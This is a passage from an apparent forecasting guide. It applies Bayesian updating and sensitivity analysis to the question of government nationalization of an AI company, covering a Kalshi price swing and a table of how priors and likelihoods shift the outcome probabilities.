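Many forecasters also treat market prices as signals. On 16 April 2026, Kalshi's contract on government control of an AI company or project fell from 43 cents to 34 cents, an implied probability of 34 percent. Two days later it was back at 43 cents. Octagon AI found no event that explained either move.

Thin trading is a simpler explanation than news for the price's fall and recovery. Each contract pays at most one dollar, and so few had changed hands that a single trader with a small budget could have moved the price. For news to explain the fall, it would have to be about 1.5 times as likely if no takeover was coming as if one was, and the recovery would require equally strong news in the other direction.

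The swing was odd by the measure of movement. At 43 percent, the market's uncertainty was 0.43 × 0.57, or 0.245, which is also the total movement it should have on average until the question is settled. Two nine-point changes, each squared, add up to 0.016. The market therefore went through almost 7 percent of its expected total movement in two days and ended exactly where it began.

In the running example, a nine-point change in this price has a likelihood ratio close to 1 unless it lasts or comes with heavy trading. It can still be a reason to look for news. If there is news, the forecaster should update on the news and leave out the price, because both have the same cause.

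### Which choices drive the result

The first worked update raised the probability of nationalization from 10 to 19 percent. The table below shows the effect of changing one input at a time. Where the prior for nationalization changes, the prior for partnership stays twice as high as the prior for arm's-length relations. Some rows add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding.

| Change to the first worked update | Nationalization | Partnership | Arm's-length relations |
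|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19% | 60% | 21% |
| Prior for nationalization of 4% | 8% | 68% | 24% |
| Prior for nationalization of 23% | 39% | 46% | 16% |
| Committee vote on party lines (0.75, 0.45, 0.45) | 12% | 66% | 23% |
| Committee vote if partial control is a substitute (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) | 4% | 71% | 25% |
| Officials usually give training instructions in private (no public order: 0.9, 0.95, 0.99) | 26% | 55% | 19% |
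| Early access more common at arm's length (0.9, 0.9, 0.6) | 16% | 50% | 35% |
| December 2026 statement and reported pause included | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Officials publicly order a change to a training run (0.4, 0.05, 0.01) | 79% | 20% | 1% |

Two judgments affect the odds of nationalization most. Moving from the low prior to the high one multiplies the odds by about 7. Treating the committee vote as a step towards a takeover rather than a substitute for one changes them by a factor of 6. Each of the other judgments changes them by less than a factor of 2. The chance of early access under arm's-length relations has little effect on nationalization, but it largely determines how the remaining probability is divided among the other outcomes.

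Forecasters who disagree should therefore compare their priors and their views about partial control before they argue about the latest news. After the four signposts, someone with the low prior who sees partial control as a substitute for nationalization would put the probability of nationalization at about 1 percent. Someone with the high prior who sees partial control as a stepping stone would put that probability at 39 percent. If officials had publicly ordered a change to a training run, those figures would be 19 and 91 percent.
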